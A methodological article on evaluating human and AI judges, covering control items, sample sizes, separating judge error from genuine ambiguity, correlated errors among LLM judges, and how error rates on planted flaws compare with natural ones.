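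The verdicts that change between runs tend to be close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judge that gives a probability for each verdict. Over five runs, the judge changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items in one test set, and its average probability for each of those items was between 0.4 and 0.6. Control items have indisputable verdicts, so an AI judge may change its verdicts less often on them than on the real outputs.

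Running the same judge repeatedly does little to correct errors that recur across runs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over several runs of the same judge. One small model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These small gains alone are weak evidence that errors recur, since majority voting would lower accuracy even if errors were independent when a judge is wrong more than half the time. The correlation between errors in different runs is stronger evidence. It was 0.94–0.97 for that model's family and 0.66–0.71 for another. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the majority vote's accuracy by about eight percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed by less than one.

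*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI models rank answers, more computation steadily reduces the random part of the error but leaves a systematic part. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the systematic part either, and Miller points out that it can make random errors permanent. If a judge passes a known-bad output 60% of the time at normal temperature, it may pass it every time at temperature zero.

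Repeated runs also don't replace more control items. If an AI judge assesses 100 items ten times and always gets the same six wrong, it makes 60 errors in 1,000 verdicts. Treating those verdicts as independent gives an interval of 4.7% to 7.6%, but the correct interval is still 2.8% to 12.5%. Researchers should average each item's verdicts first and calculate the interval from the 100 averages, or count each item once if its verdicts never change.

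Unreadable verdicts should be counted separately. In an early test by Ayyagari, software couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers until he forced the model to use a fixed format. If the software records "fail" whenever it can't read an answer, a formatting problem will look like a high false rejection rate.

### How many control items are enough

The square-root rule mentioned earlier comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013). They studied people estimating quantities, such as the prices of household goods or the points difference in football games. In their simplest model, each worker has a bias, such as always guessing too low, plus random noise. Their two-stage method first estimates the worker's bias from control questions, then subtracts it from the worker's other answers.

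If a worker answers ℓ questions, of which *k* are control questions, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/*k*) / (ℓ − *k*)

More control questions reduce the error in the estimated bias (the 1/*k* term) but leave fewer real answers to average. The best *k* is close to √ℓ, though with 500 questions, any *k* from 5 to 80 gives an error within about 11% of the minimum.

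The best number of controls is about √(2ℓ) if workers differ in how noisy they are instead of in their bias, and about √(3ℓ) if they differ in both. A joint method, which also scores workers by how well they agree with each other, needs only about ℓ/√*n*, where *n* is the number of real questions, but it relies on the model being right. When Liu and colleagues deliberately used a model that ignored bias, the joint method needed almost half of all questions to be controls and still did worse than the two-stage method.

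They tested the rule on price estimates by 155 students and football forecasts by 386 people. It fitted the forecasts well. The best number of control items for prices was somewhat higher than the rule predicted, but using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly. The students all tended to guess prices too low, which comparing them with each other could not have revealed. The paper, published at NeurIPS, covers only numerical estimates, though the authors told reviewers they expected the square-root rule to hold for answers in categories too. One reviewer objected that most online workers do only a few tasks, whereas the analysis assumes everyone does the same number.

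The square-root rule is designed to make the final answers accurate. An imprecise estimate of one worker's bias does limited harm to those answers, because many workers answer each question and their remaining errors partly cancel out. The invented study, however, needs the error rate itself, and 22 control items per judge would give only 22 verdicts on known-good outputs. Even if all 22 were right, the judge's false rejection rate could still be as high as 13%.

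The simple interval formula gives the number of independent verdicts that a study needs for each kind of control item:

| Wanted precision | True rate about 4% | True rate about 8% | True rate about 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 5 percentage points | 60 | 115 | 200 |
| ± 3 points | 165 | 315 | 550 |
| ± 2 points | 370 | 710 | 1,230 |
| ± 1 point | 1,480 | 2,830 | 4,900 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many verdicts. The smallest verdict counts are rough, because 60 verdicts at a 4% error rate would contain only two or three errors. If two judges' mistakes are unrelated, each output they both judge counts as two verdicts, so 710 verdicts would take 355 known-bad outputs. At 15 minutes per output, each judge would spend 89 hours on these, nearly as long as on the 400 real outputs. If the judges always fail on the same items, the study needs 710 outputs.

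The numbers of known-good and known-bad control items don't have to be equal. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each, then add more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty of the final result. If 90% of the real outputs in the invented study are good, the best split of the 100 control items for estimating the judges' overall error rate on the real outputs is about 87 known-good and 13 known-bad, which would narrow the interval by about a fifth. However, the false acceptance rate would then rest on only 26 verdicts, and the researchers don't know in advance how many real outputs are good. An even split is safer unless they have a reliable estimate of that number from earlier work.

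## Separating error from ambiguity in the disagreement on real items

The two judges in the invented study wrongly fail 4% of known-good outputs and wrongly pass 8% of known-bad ones. They disagree on 22% of the real outputs. To compare these figures, the researchers have to convert the error rates for one judge into a disagreement rate for two.

### How often two judges differ by mistake

Suppose that two judges each give the wrong verdict on a share *e* of clear outputs, and that one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that judge A is wrong and judge B is right is *e*(1 − *e*), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so

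expected error disagreement = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

This comes to 7.7% for good outputs, where *e* is 4%, and 14.7% for bad ones, where *e* is 8%.

If judge A's error rate is *e*<sub>A</sub> and judge B's is *e*<sub>B</sub>, the formula becomes

*e*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>B</sub>) + *e*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>A</sub>) = *e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> − 2*e*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub>

For a given average error rate, judges disagree least when they are equally reliable, but unequal reliability adds little disagreement when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of judges with error rates of 3% and 9%.

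If we assume for now that half of the real outputs are good, the expected error disagreement is the average of 7.7% and 14.7%, which is 11.2%, or about 45 of the 400 outputs. Subtracting it from the observed 22% leaves an excess disagreement of 10.8 percentage points, or about 43 outputs.

Some measures of ambiguity omit this subtraction. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) defines an item's ambiguity as the probability that an annotator thinks the task has no solution, or that a second annotator gives a different answer. The definition treats annotators as interchangeable and has no separate term for mistakes. In the invented study, it would count all 88 disagreements as ambiguity, including those caused by a judge misreading a report.

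### From excess disagreement to a share of ambiguous outputs

Judges will agree on some ambiguous outputs by chance, so there must be more ambiguous outputs than excess disagreements. To estimate how many, the researchers need to assume how the judges behave on them. The simplest assumption is the coin flip of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in which each judge independently passes half of the ambiguous outputs. The judges then disagree on 50% of ambiguous outputs and 11.2% of clear ones. If *a* is the ambiguous share, then

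0.50*a* + 0.112(1 − *a*) = 0.22

*a* = (0.22 − 0.112) / (0.50 − 0.112) ≈ 0.28

About 111 of the 400 outputs would be ambiguous. The judges would disagree on about 56 of these and on about 32 of the 289 clear ones. The 56 is higher than the 43 excess disagreements because the subtraction allowed for mistakes on all 400 outputs, but judges can make mistakes only on the clear ones. Excess disagreement therefore understates how many disagreements come from ambiguity.

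The model of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman leaves out errors on easy items. Under that model, 0.22/0.50 = 44% of the outputs would be ambiguous. Allowing for the error rate measured on control items lowers the number of ambiguous outputs by about 65.

The formula has the same structure as the one Lee and colleagues use to correct an AI judge's pass rate. Both take a rate observed in a mixture of two kinds of output, subtract the rate expected for one kind, and divide by the difference between the rates expected for the two kinds.

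The estimate of 28% depends on four assumptions:

- The judges split evenly and independently on ambiguous outputs.
- The researchers know the mix of good and bad outputs.
- The judges err as often on clear real outputs as on control items.
- One judge's errors are independent of the other's.

### How judges split on ambiguous outputs

Judges who pass outputs when in doubt will pass most ambiguous ones. If both judges pass 80% of them, they will disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them, and the estimated ambiguous share rises to 0.108/(0.32 − 0.112), or 52%. If both pass about 87%, they will disagree on 22% of ambiguous outputs, and all 400 outputs could be ambiguous.

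The estimate is lower when the two judges lean in opposite directions on ambiguous outputs. If judge A passes 80% of these outputs and judge B passes 20%, they disagree on 68% of them, and the estimated share falls to 19%. The estimate is lowest, at 12%, when A passes every ambiguous output and B fails every one.

The verdicts can reveal opposite leanings but not shared ones, as with the coin-flip model earlier. If the judges have the same leaning, about 44 of the 88 disagreements should go in each direction, and each count would usually fall between 35 and 53 by chance. With the opposite leanings above, A would pass and B would fail the output in about 67 of the 88.

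Mistakes can also produce a lopsided count. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a system in which two AI judges scored answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The system discarded about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and the researchers examined some of these to see why the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of the discarded cases. In one example, the rubric required the answer to name a hormone and mention a related process in the gut, and the judges differed over how heavily to penalise an incomplete explanation. The researchers concluded that the rubric was explicit and that GPT-4o-mini applied it less strictly.

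Control items can help distinguish these explanations. If judge A is lenient because A overlooks flaws, A will pass more known-bad outputs than judge B. If A is as accurate as B on the control items but passes more of the real outputs, A probably reads the instructions more generously.

Researchers can also measure how often judges disagree on ambiguous items instead of assuming 50%. Some candidate control items will fail the acceptance test because experts can defend both verdicts. If researchers mix 50 of these into the work and the judges disagree on 16, the estimated rate is 32%. This estimate is rough, and the items have to resemble the ambiguous outputs in the study.

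### The mix of good and bad outputs

The expected error disagreement of 11.2% assumes that half of the clear outputs are good. If all were good, it would be 7.7%, and the ambiguous share would be 34%. If all were bad, the figures would be 14.7% and 21%. A wrong guess about the mix of good and bad outputs therefore distorts the estimate less than a wrong guess about the split.

Researchers can estimate the mix of good and bad outputs from the judges' pass rate. If the judges pass 60% of the real outputs and none are ambiguous, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives (0.60 − 0.08)/(0.96 − 0.08), or 59% good. If instead 28% are ambiguous and each judge passes half of those, about 63% of the clear outputs are good. The ambiguous share comes out at 29–30% with either figure, so a rough estimate of the mix is enough.

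Ambiguity may also be more common in one class of items than in the other. *Unequal Voices* (2025) had people guess from AI-written texts whether the speaker was queer, and counted a text as ambiguous if nothing in it indicated the answer. It used the same coin-flip assumption, but estimated the ambiguous share separately for texts about queer and non-queer speakers. The researchers knew which group each text belonged to, and they estimated ambiguity and annotator accuracy from the same labels. In the invented study, nobody knows the right verdict for a real output, so its researchers need the control items to measure accuracy.

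### Carrying the uncertainty through

The pooled error rate in the invented study is 6%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. If the true rate is 3.5%, the expected error disagreement is 6.8% and the ambiguous share is 35%. If it is 10.2%, the expected error disagreement is 18.3% and the ambiguous share is 12%. Uncertainty about the error rate alone could therefore change the estimated ambiguous share by a factor of about three.

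The real outputs also add uncertainty, because another 400 would probably not produce exactly 88 disagreements. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both kinds of uncertainty by simulation. An AI judge classified pairs from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, and the researchers measured its accuracy on 164 pairs with known answers. They repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of the papers and new accuracy figures that could have arisen by chance. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

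In the invented study, the researchers would resample the 400 real outputs and the control verdicts and recalculate the ambiguous share each time. A standard approximation gives an interval of about 13% to 43% for this share. The real outputs and the control items contribute about equally to the interval's width, so the researchers would need more of both to narrow it much.

If the judges split 80–20 on ambiguous outputs, the interval widens to about 28% to 75%, because the calculation divides by the difference between the disagreement rates on ambiguous and clear outputs. That difference is 0.39 for an even split but only 0.21 for an 80–20 split. Fiedler warns that corrections of this type become unstable when the divisor is small.

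None of these intervals allows for the possibility that the judges err more often on real outputs than on control items. Errors alone would explain all 88 disagreements if judges erred on about 12.6% of real outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a set of possible values when the test items don't cover the material in the study.

### When judges make the same mistakes

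Two judges may be wrong about the same output for the same reason. For example, both may miss that a report uses an outdated dataset or accept a confident but false claim. They then agree, so their errors cause less disagreement than the formula predicts.

The correlation *r* between the judges' errors measures how far this happens. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same outputs. If both judges have an error rate of *e*, they are both wrong on a share *e*<sup>2</sup> + *re*(1 − *e*) of clear outputs. Judge A alone is wrong on the rest of A's errors, which is

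*e* − *e*<sup>2</sup> − *re*(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

The same is true of judge B, so

expected error disagreement = 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

If researchers ignore a positive correlation, they subtract too much and underestimate the ambiguity.

Large correlations are common among AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two AI responses in 1,133 pairs whose right answer was known. Their ten judges were five small models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. To show what this costs, they calculated the number of independent judges that would estimate the average error rate equally precisely. For *n* judges, it is

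*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges. Hossain and colleagues stress that this figure describes lost information, and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

With *r* = 0.21, the expected error disagreement in the invented study falls from 11.2% to 8.8%. The excess rises to 13.2 points, and the ambiguous share rises to (0.22 − 0.088)/(0.50 − 0.088), or about 32%. Across 68 smaller groups of judges, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, which would put the share between 30% and 33%.

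More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the right response 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't lower the correlation, which was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a small one reduced it to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two times in three, so pairing judges this way makes their errors more independent but also more frequent.

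*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

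| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Expected error disagreement | Ambiguous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 11.2% | 28% |
| 0.07 | A frontier and a small model, Hossain and colleagues | 10.4% | 29% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges from five small models, Hossain and colleagues | 8.8% | 32% |
| 0.39 | Nine models, Kohli | 6.8% | 35% |
| 0.56 | Three frontier models, Hossain and colleagues | 4.9% | 38% |
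| 1 | Errors always on the same outputs | 0% | 44% |

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models three tasks from the collection of human-labelled data that Kohli used. By the formula above, the 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent ones, because they so often made errors on the same items.

### Shared errors or shared readings

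Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 choose another, the studies by Kohli and by Li and colleagues count the second answer as wrong. Models that lean towards the same minority reading then appear to share a mistake. Li and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the whole spread of human answers, and found the 32 judges equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. The two measures assess different things, but the panel's effective size is small by both.

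Defensible readings of ambiguous items are unlikely to explain all of the correlation between judges. Kohli separately analyzed the 179 items on which at least 80% of the people agreed, the closest thing in that study to control items. On these items, the nine judges still gave only as much information as 2.7 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

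*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests another way a wrong answer key can make judges appear to share an error. The researchers checked three language models' verdicts on 84 cases that one judge model had gotten wrong with high confidence. Of the 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation the paper offers for such repeats is that the written criterion clearly points to one answer but the human label departs from it, so every judge that follows the text is marked wrong. Control items with a written reason for each verdict avoid this problem, because someone has checked the verdict against the instructions.

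Other shared errors are real mistakes with a common cause. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges marked answers to riddles from different cultures, and about two-thirds of their errors were shared. Each judge rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but only about 5% of answers that were simply correct. If two-thirds of the 12 wrong verdicts on the invented study's control items were shared, eight of them would come from four outputs that both judges got wrong. The judges would then disagree on only four of the 100 control items, and the ambiguous share would be 39%.

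Judges who share mistakes probably also share readings of ambiguous outputs, in which case they would not split independently on those outputs, as assumed. If their verdicts on ambiguous outputs also have a correlation of 0.21, they will disagree on 39.5% of those outputs instead of 50%, and the estimated ambiguous share rises from 32% to 43%.

Clarifying the instructions is not a reliable way to check the estimate when the judges are AI models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that finds the rubric clauses on which AI judges disagree and rewrites them without any new human verdicts. Afterwards the judges agreed more with each other, but not more with people. A fall in disagreement may therefore mean only that the judges now read the rubric the same way, which may not be the way it was intended.

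### Measuring shared errors on the control items

If both judges see the same control items, researchers can count how often the judges disagree on them. If the judges give 12 wrong verdicts on 12 different outputs, they disagree on 12% of the control items, and the ambiguous share is 26%. If the 12 wrong verdicts include two outputs that both judges got wrong, they disagree on 8%, and the share is 33%. The count already includes any correlation between the judges' errors, so researchers don't need to estimate *r* or borrow it from another study.

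The count is imprecise in a small study. With the invented study's error rates, two independent judges would both err on an average of about 0.4 items in 100 control items, and judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 would both err on about 1.6, so seeing one such item would hardly distinguish the two cases. With 1,000 control items, the averages would be 4 and 16, which are easy to tell apart. AI judges can feasibly rate that many, although somebody still has to make and check the items. For human judges, researchers will usually have to calculate the ambiguous share for several plausible values of *r* and report the range.

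The correlation may also differ between control items and real outputs. If real outputs contain traps that the control items lack, the judges will share more errors on the real outputs, and researchers who use the control items' correlation will underestimate the ambiguity.

### Using careful people's errors as the measure of ambiguity

Another way to measure ambiguity is to look at the errors of people who are unlikely to be careless. Xu and colleagues did this in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* to find out how much of an AI model's error comes from the task itself. They used four tasks from education research: classifying learning objectives, classifying teachers' moves in tutoring conversations, rating how far a teacher builds on what a student said, and rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. Each dataset had labels from earlier annotators,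 who had resolved their disagreements, and the researchers treated these labels as correct.

Two graduate students in education then labelled 40 samples for each task, with the precautions against fatigue mentioned earlier. Any label that differed from the earlier one counted as an error. The researchers assumed that such careful people err mainly because the task is ambiguous, although they acknowledge that some random mistakes may remain. If the people's error rate is *H* and the AI model's is *M*, the part of the model's error that they attribute to the task is

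*M* × *H* / (*H* + *M*)

and the rest is the model's own fault. They calculated this separately for small errors, where the label was one step away on the scale, and for larger ones.

Some of the evidence supports the measure. The students ranked the tasks by how blurred the categories felt, and the rankings matched the pattern of their errors. But a task with clear answers could also feel blurred and produce errors if it was hard for these students.

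The researchers also found that the part they attributed to the task differed by less than 1% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 was more accurate. They took this as evidence that better models don't remove ambiguity. But the formula would often produce such stability whatever caused the errors. If people err on 15% of samples, the formula attributes 11.3 points to the task for a model that errs on 45%, and 10.5 points for a better model that errs on 35%. The formula can also underestimate ambiguity. If people and the model both err on 15% of samples and ambiguity causes all of those errors, the formula attributes only half of the model's errors to the task.

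The main results also use only 20 samples per task, so each human error rate comes from 40 labels. If ten of those labels were wrong, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40% even if the two students' errors were independent.

The two methods need different things to be true. Xu and colleagues need an answer key for the real material and people who make almost no mistakes. The control-item method needs neither, since it uses outputs with indisputable verdicts and lets the judges make mistakes, provided they make them equally often on real outputs. In some situations, the methods would give opposite answers:

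| Situation | Control items | Careful people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every output is clear, and even careful people slip on 6% of them | No ambiguity: the judges disagree on 11.3% of outputs, as expected from errors alone | Ambiguity: all of the people's slips count as the task's fault |
| Every output is clear, but long real reports tire the judges in a way that short control items don't | Ambiguity: the judges disagree more on real outputs than the control items predict | No ambiguity, if people with unlimited time make no mistakes |
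| The instructions are unclear, and both judges happen to read them the same way, but the people who made the answer key read them differently | No ambiguity: the judges don't disagree | Ambiguity, if the careful people read the instructions as the judges do |
| The instructions are unclear, and the two judges read them differently, but the careful people share the answer key's reading | Ambiguity: the judges disagree more than errors can explain | No ambiguity: the people match the answer key |

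The methods can also give different results when judges make errors because they lack a skill. If careful people don't know enough statistics to spot a real flaw, the method that relies on their judgments counts the flaw as ambiguous. The control-item method makes the same mistake if all the control items are easy, but not if some of them require the same statistical knowledge.

Researchers can combine the methods by giving the careful people the control items too. If two graduate students get 2% of the control items wrong and disagree with the answer key on 15% of the real ones, carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the 15%, which could instead come from ambiguity, a lack of skill or a wrong answer key.

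## Whether error rates on easy items hold for hard ones

The estimate that 28% of the real outputs in the invented study are ambiguous assumes that the judges err as often on clear real outputs as they did on the control items, which tend to be easier.

### The break-even error rate

For most rates of disagreement between two judges, there is an error rate at which mistakes alone would produce all of it. Two judges who each err independently on a share *e* of clear outputs disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of them. If *D* is the disagreement observed on real outputs, the *break-even error rate* is the value of *e* that satisfies

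2*e*(1 − *e*) = *D*

This quadratic equation has two solutions when *D* is below 50%. One is above 50% and describes judges who are usually wrong. The other is

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*D*)) / 2

With a *D* of 22%, the square root is 0.748 and the break-even error rate is 12.6%. If the judges erred about twice as often on the real outputs as on the control items, their errors alone would account for all the disagreement. Chance variation in the control verdicts probably wouldn't hide an error rate that high, since the 95% interval for the pooled rate ends at 10.2%. But the judges could still err that often on the real outputs if those are harder to judge than the control items.

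The break-even rate is lower when two judges disagree less. The graduate students who judged phone-operating agents disagreed 11.6% of the time on average, so their break-even rate is 6.2%. An error rate like the one in the invented study would explain nearly all of their disagreement. Im's two judges disagreed on 35% of conversations about company policy, so their break-even rate is 22.6%. The claim that the task is ambiguous is safer in Im's study, because it would be wrong only if the judges were careless on more than a fifth of the conversations.

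The formula treats the two judges as equally reliable. If one of them never made a mistake, the other would have to be wrong on 22% of outputs, which lowers the average error rate to 11%. Shared errors raise the break-even rate by more than this. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.21, the average among Hossain and colleagues' ten judges, the break-even rate rises to 16.7%. At 0.56, the figure for three frontier models, it reaches 50%, so the judges would have to guess at random on clear outputs.

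Smaller differences between the error rates on control items and on real outputs also matter. The table shows what happens in the invented study if both error rates on clear real outputs differ from the control rates by the same factor. The assumptions are that half of the clear outputs are good, errors are independent, and the judges split evenly on ambiguous outputs.

| Errors on clear real outputs, compared with control items | False rejection | False acceptance | Expected error disagreement | Ambiguous share |
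|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 2% | 4% | 5.8% | 37% |
| The same | 4% | 8% | 11.2% | 28% |
| 1.5 times as many | 6% | 12% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Twice as many | 8% | 16% | 20.8% | 4% |
| 2.1 times as many | 8.6% | 17.1% | 22.0% | 0% |

### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint comparison offers good evidence on whether error rates on easy items hold for hard ones, because researchers who collect the prints themselves know which finger made each one, however hard the comparison is. Examiners in crime laboratories take routine proficiency tests, which critics have long considered too easy. Examiners surveyed after one test agreed that it was fairly easy, and they made few errors on it. The items most like their casework seemed hardest to them and had the poorest prints.

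Koehler and Liu (2021), in *Fingerprint error rate on close non‐matches*, studied a mandatory proficiency test that included two much harder comparisons. In each, the prints came from different fingers but had many features in common and few that differed. Examiners are increasingly likely to meet such pairs as the databases they search grow. Among the answers counted from the 125 participating agencies, 17 of 107 were false matches for the first pair (15.9%) and 27 of 96 for the second (28.1%).

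Two agencies with these error rates would disagree about whether the prints match on about 27% of pairs like the first and 40% of pairs like the second. One agency would be wrong each time, because "match" is the wrong answer for both pairs. Researchers who estimated the error rate from easy test items would attribute most of this disagreement to ambiguity.

Larger studies report far lower rates. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested working examiners on prints found by searching the FBI's database. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) says that 156 examiners each had 100 pairs to compare. The published false positive rate was 0.29%, so the rates on Koehler and Liu's two close pairs, 15.9% and 28.1%, were about 55 and 97 times as high. Some of that gap may come from the people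 tested, since Koehler and Liu's agencies were in China rather than the United States. They also had only two close pairs, and the difference between the rates on those pairs shows how much the choice of pair can matter.

Legal critics have objected to pooled figures like 0.29%. They argue that an error rate averaged over easy and hard comparisons is misleading in a trial that depends on a hard one, and they doubt that the study's conditions resembled casework. The first objection applies less to a study of judges of AI outputs, because a court needs the error rate for one particular comparison, while the researchers in the invented study need the average over all of their real outputs. A pooled rate would work well for the researchers if the control items had the same mix of easy and hard outputs as the real ones.

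The mix of easy and hard items can change the result a great deal even if the judges stay the same. Suppose the judges err on 2% of easy outputs and 22% of hard ones. If a fifth of the control items are hard, the pooled error rate is 6%. If half of the clear real outputs are hard, the error rate on those outputs is 12%. From the control items, the researchers would expect mistakes to cause disagreement on about 10% of clear outputs, when the true figure is 19%. They would then estimate that 30% of the real outputs are ambiguous, when 9% are.

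The 19% is a little lower than the 21% that the formula gives for an error rate of 12%, because both judges make most of their mistakes on the hard outputs and so more often make them on the same ones. Differences in difficulty therefore produce correlated errors even when the judges share no habits or training. In this example, the average error rate would have to be about 14% for mistakes to explain all of the disagreement.

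### Planted flaws of different sizes

Studies of AI reviewers and their human supervisors show that error rates depend sharply on the flaw. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether 12 people with teaching experience would notice wrong scores from an AI judge. The AI rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers changed some of these scores by at least two points and told participants only that the AI could be wrong. Participants were counted as catching a changed score if they rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5.

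The experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. With the same experts and videos, a researcher who planted only four-point errors would report a false acceptance rate of 45%, while one who planted only two-point errors would report 71%.

These percentages are rough, because Dong and colleagues had only 26 planted errors to divide among the three sizes. The smallest errors may also be partly ambiguous. The researchers left out cases where the experts' own scores showed no clear consensus, but experts scoring the same quality of the same video without the AI still typically differed from the average by about a point, so someone could reasonably defend a few of the planted scores that were two points off. As flaws get smaller, it becomes harder to be sure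 that missing them is a mistake.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used flaws that are easier to verify. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error was a result whose second decimal place differed between the abstract and the body. A blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. Eleven AI reviewers read all the papers, and a twelfth read only the astrophysics papers.

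Almost every reviewer caught a larger share of blatant errors than of subtle ones. The three strongest caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained on past reviews caught less than 5% of the blatant ones. The reviewers ranked in nearly the same order at every level of severity. Easy flaws can therefore show which of two judges is better, but not how often either errs on hard work.

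The type of flaw mattered as much as its severity. GPT-5.5, working from detailed instructions, caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the errors in what the papers claimed about their sources. In the machine-learning papers, it caught 58% of the errors about sources. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the higher rate partly to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better, and partly to more of the errors being noticeable to anyone with a general knowledge of the field. An error rate measured on one set of papers may therefore not hold for another, even when researchers create the same kinds of flaw in the same way.

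If the known-bad outputs in the invented study all contained arithmetic slips, their false acceptance rate would be weak evidence of how often judges miss misquoted sources. The severity labels don't solve this problem, because the researchers calibrated them only within each type of error. A subtle mistake of one type may be easier to find than a clear one of another.

Researchers can also choose an error rate without meaning to. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was so basic that the AI reviewers scored near the maximum, so he made the errors harder, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. For example, he removed a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30.

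The first set alone would have suggested that AI reviewers almost never miss a flaw, but after the revisions the best of them missed 29%. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, which a test made only of inserted mistakes would not cover. Litvak spot-checked the errors instead of verifying all of them by hand, so a few of those counted as missed may not be real errors.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

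Flaws that researchers plant may differ from those that occur naturally, because they haven't been through the checks that a person or AI agent makes before finishing a piece of work. If an agent reruns its code and rereads its report before handing it in, the natural flaws that remain are the ones it missed.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested AI reviewers on both planted and natural flaws. For the planted flaws, they had AI models insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 published conference papers, one contradiction per copy. They first mapped the claims in each paper so they could tell a contradiction in a main claim from one in a minor detail. For the natural flaws, they used papers that authors had withdrawn from a public archive with a comment about what was wrong.

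Their own reviewer, the best of those tested, missed fewer than 30% of the gravest planted flaws, which were contradictions in main claims. It missed 74% of the natural errors in withdrawn papers even when any similar criticism counted as a match, and 84% when the match had to be exact. Each miss is a false acceptance.

Teo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, planted errors may be easier to spot because an AI model made them. People who rated a sample of 50 found that 34% did not fit with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Second, the withdrawn papers came mainly from mathematics and physics, whereas the reviewers had been built for machine-learning papers. Some authors' withdrawal comments were also too vague to match confidently to the reviews' criticisms. One said only that a particular lemma was flawed, and the AI that scored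 the reviews did not count a criticism of that lemma's proof as an exact match.

The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would matter. If the judges in the invented study missed 20% of natural flaws instead of 8%, and still wrongly failed 4% of good outputs, the ambiguous share would fall from 28% to 7%.

A natural error in the EduPanel videos shows how careful screening of planted errors can make the problem worse. A biology video said that DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before the division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues had excluded any planted error that took outside knowledge to recognise. The rule was sensible because it gave the experts a fair chance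 of noticing each error. But it also excluded every error like the one about DNA, so the scores on planted errors couldn't measure how often experts make that kind of skill error.

All 12 experts made the same mistake, so it caused no disagreement. It would make their verdicts less accurate without affecting the estimate of ambiguity. Lack of skill inflates that estimate only when some judges have the skill and others don't.

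Litvak proposes correcting for the difference between planted and natural flaws by estimating how common each type of natural error is. If AI reviewers catch only 10% of planted errors of some type, researchers would assume that there are ten times as many natural errors of that type as the reviewers report. He notes that this doesn't work for types of error that no system catches. The method also assumes that reviewers catch natural errors at the same rate as planted errors of the same type.

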